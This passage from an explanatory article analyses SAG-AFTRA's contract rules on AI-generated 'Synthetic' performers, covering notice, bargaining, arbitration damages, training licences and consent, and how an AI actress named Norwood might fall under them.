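- The producer uses it in a role for which no human performer has been hired.
- It is meant to look like a human performer, and clearly does.
- Nobody could recognise it as a particular performer.
- No human provides its voice.

The studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they don't intend to use a Synthetic in a human role that a person would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value". The contract doesn't define that phrase, but the producer has to show the extra value over both a human performer and a digital replica of a real actor. Including the replica makes the test stricter, because a replica can do nearly everything a Synthetic can, and using one requires the actor's consent and payment.

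A producer who wants to use a Synthetic must notify the union and bargain, which Crabtree-Ireland expects to take about a month. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages larger than the actor's pay would have been. The risk of such damages could deter a studio more than a fixed fee would. If a production saves $50,000 by using a Synthetic and has a 25% chance of losing the case, damages of $200,000 would cancel the expected saving.

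These rules apply however the developer trained the model, so a Synthetic made entirely from licensed data requires the same notice and bargaining as one made with Veo 3. The union therefore seems to have been much more concerned in these talks about lost work than about training, though it was negotiating with studios, which didn't train most of these models.

One clause does deal with training. If a producer sells an outside AI company the right to train a public, commercial system on its performances, the producer must notify the union and, on request, discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause doesn't guarantee actors a payment or a veto. A model could be fully licensed while the performers in its training data received nothing, and SAG-AFTRA's complaint about permission and compensation would still apply.

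Under the previous contract, from 2023, a producer must get a performer's consent before prompting an AI system with her name and features to create a synthetic performer with an eye, ear, nose or mouth recognisable as hers, according to SAG-AFTRA's summary. This rule doesn't cover a resemblance that comes from the training data, as the likeness to Kim Kardashian in Norwood's early pictures probably did.

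Norwood may not always count as a Synthetic. She would meet the definition in a prompted scene with a generated voice, but she would fail at least two of its conditions if a production hired Van der Velden to act and voice the role.

*Misaligned* also benefits from casting Norwood as an AI being, because the studios' promise concerns human roles. Crabtree-Ireland himself mentions that producers may give a character's being synthetic as a reason for using a Synthetic. The contract also binds only producers who have signed it. But Van der Velden told Halliwell that "very well-known Hollywood directors, writers, actors" are working on the film, and SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to act for producers without a union agreement. If those actors are members, Particle6 may have to sign a union agreement.
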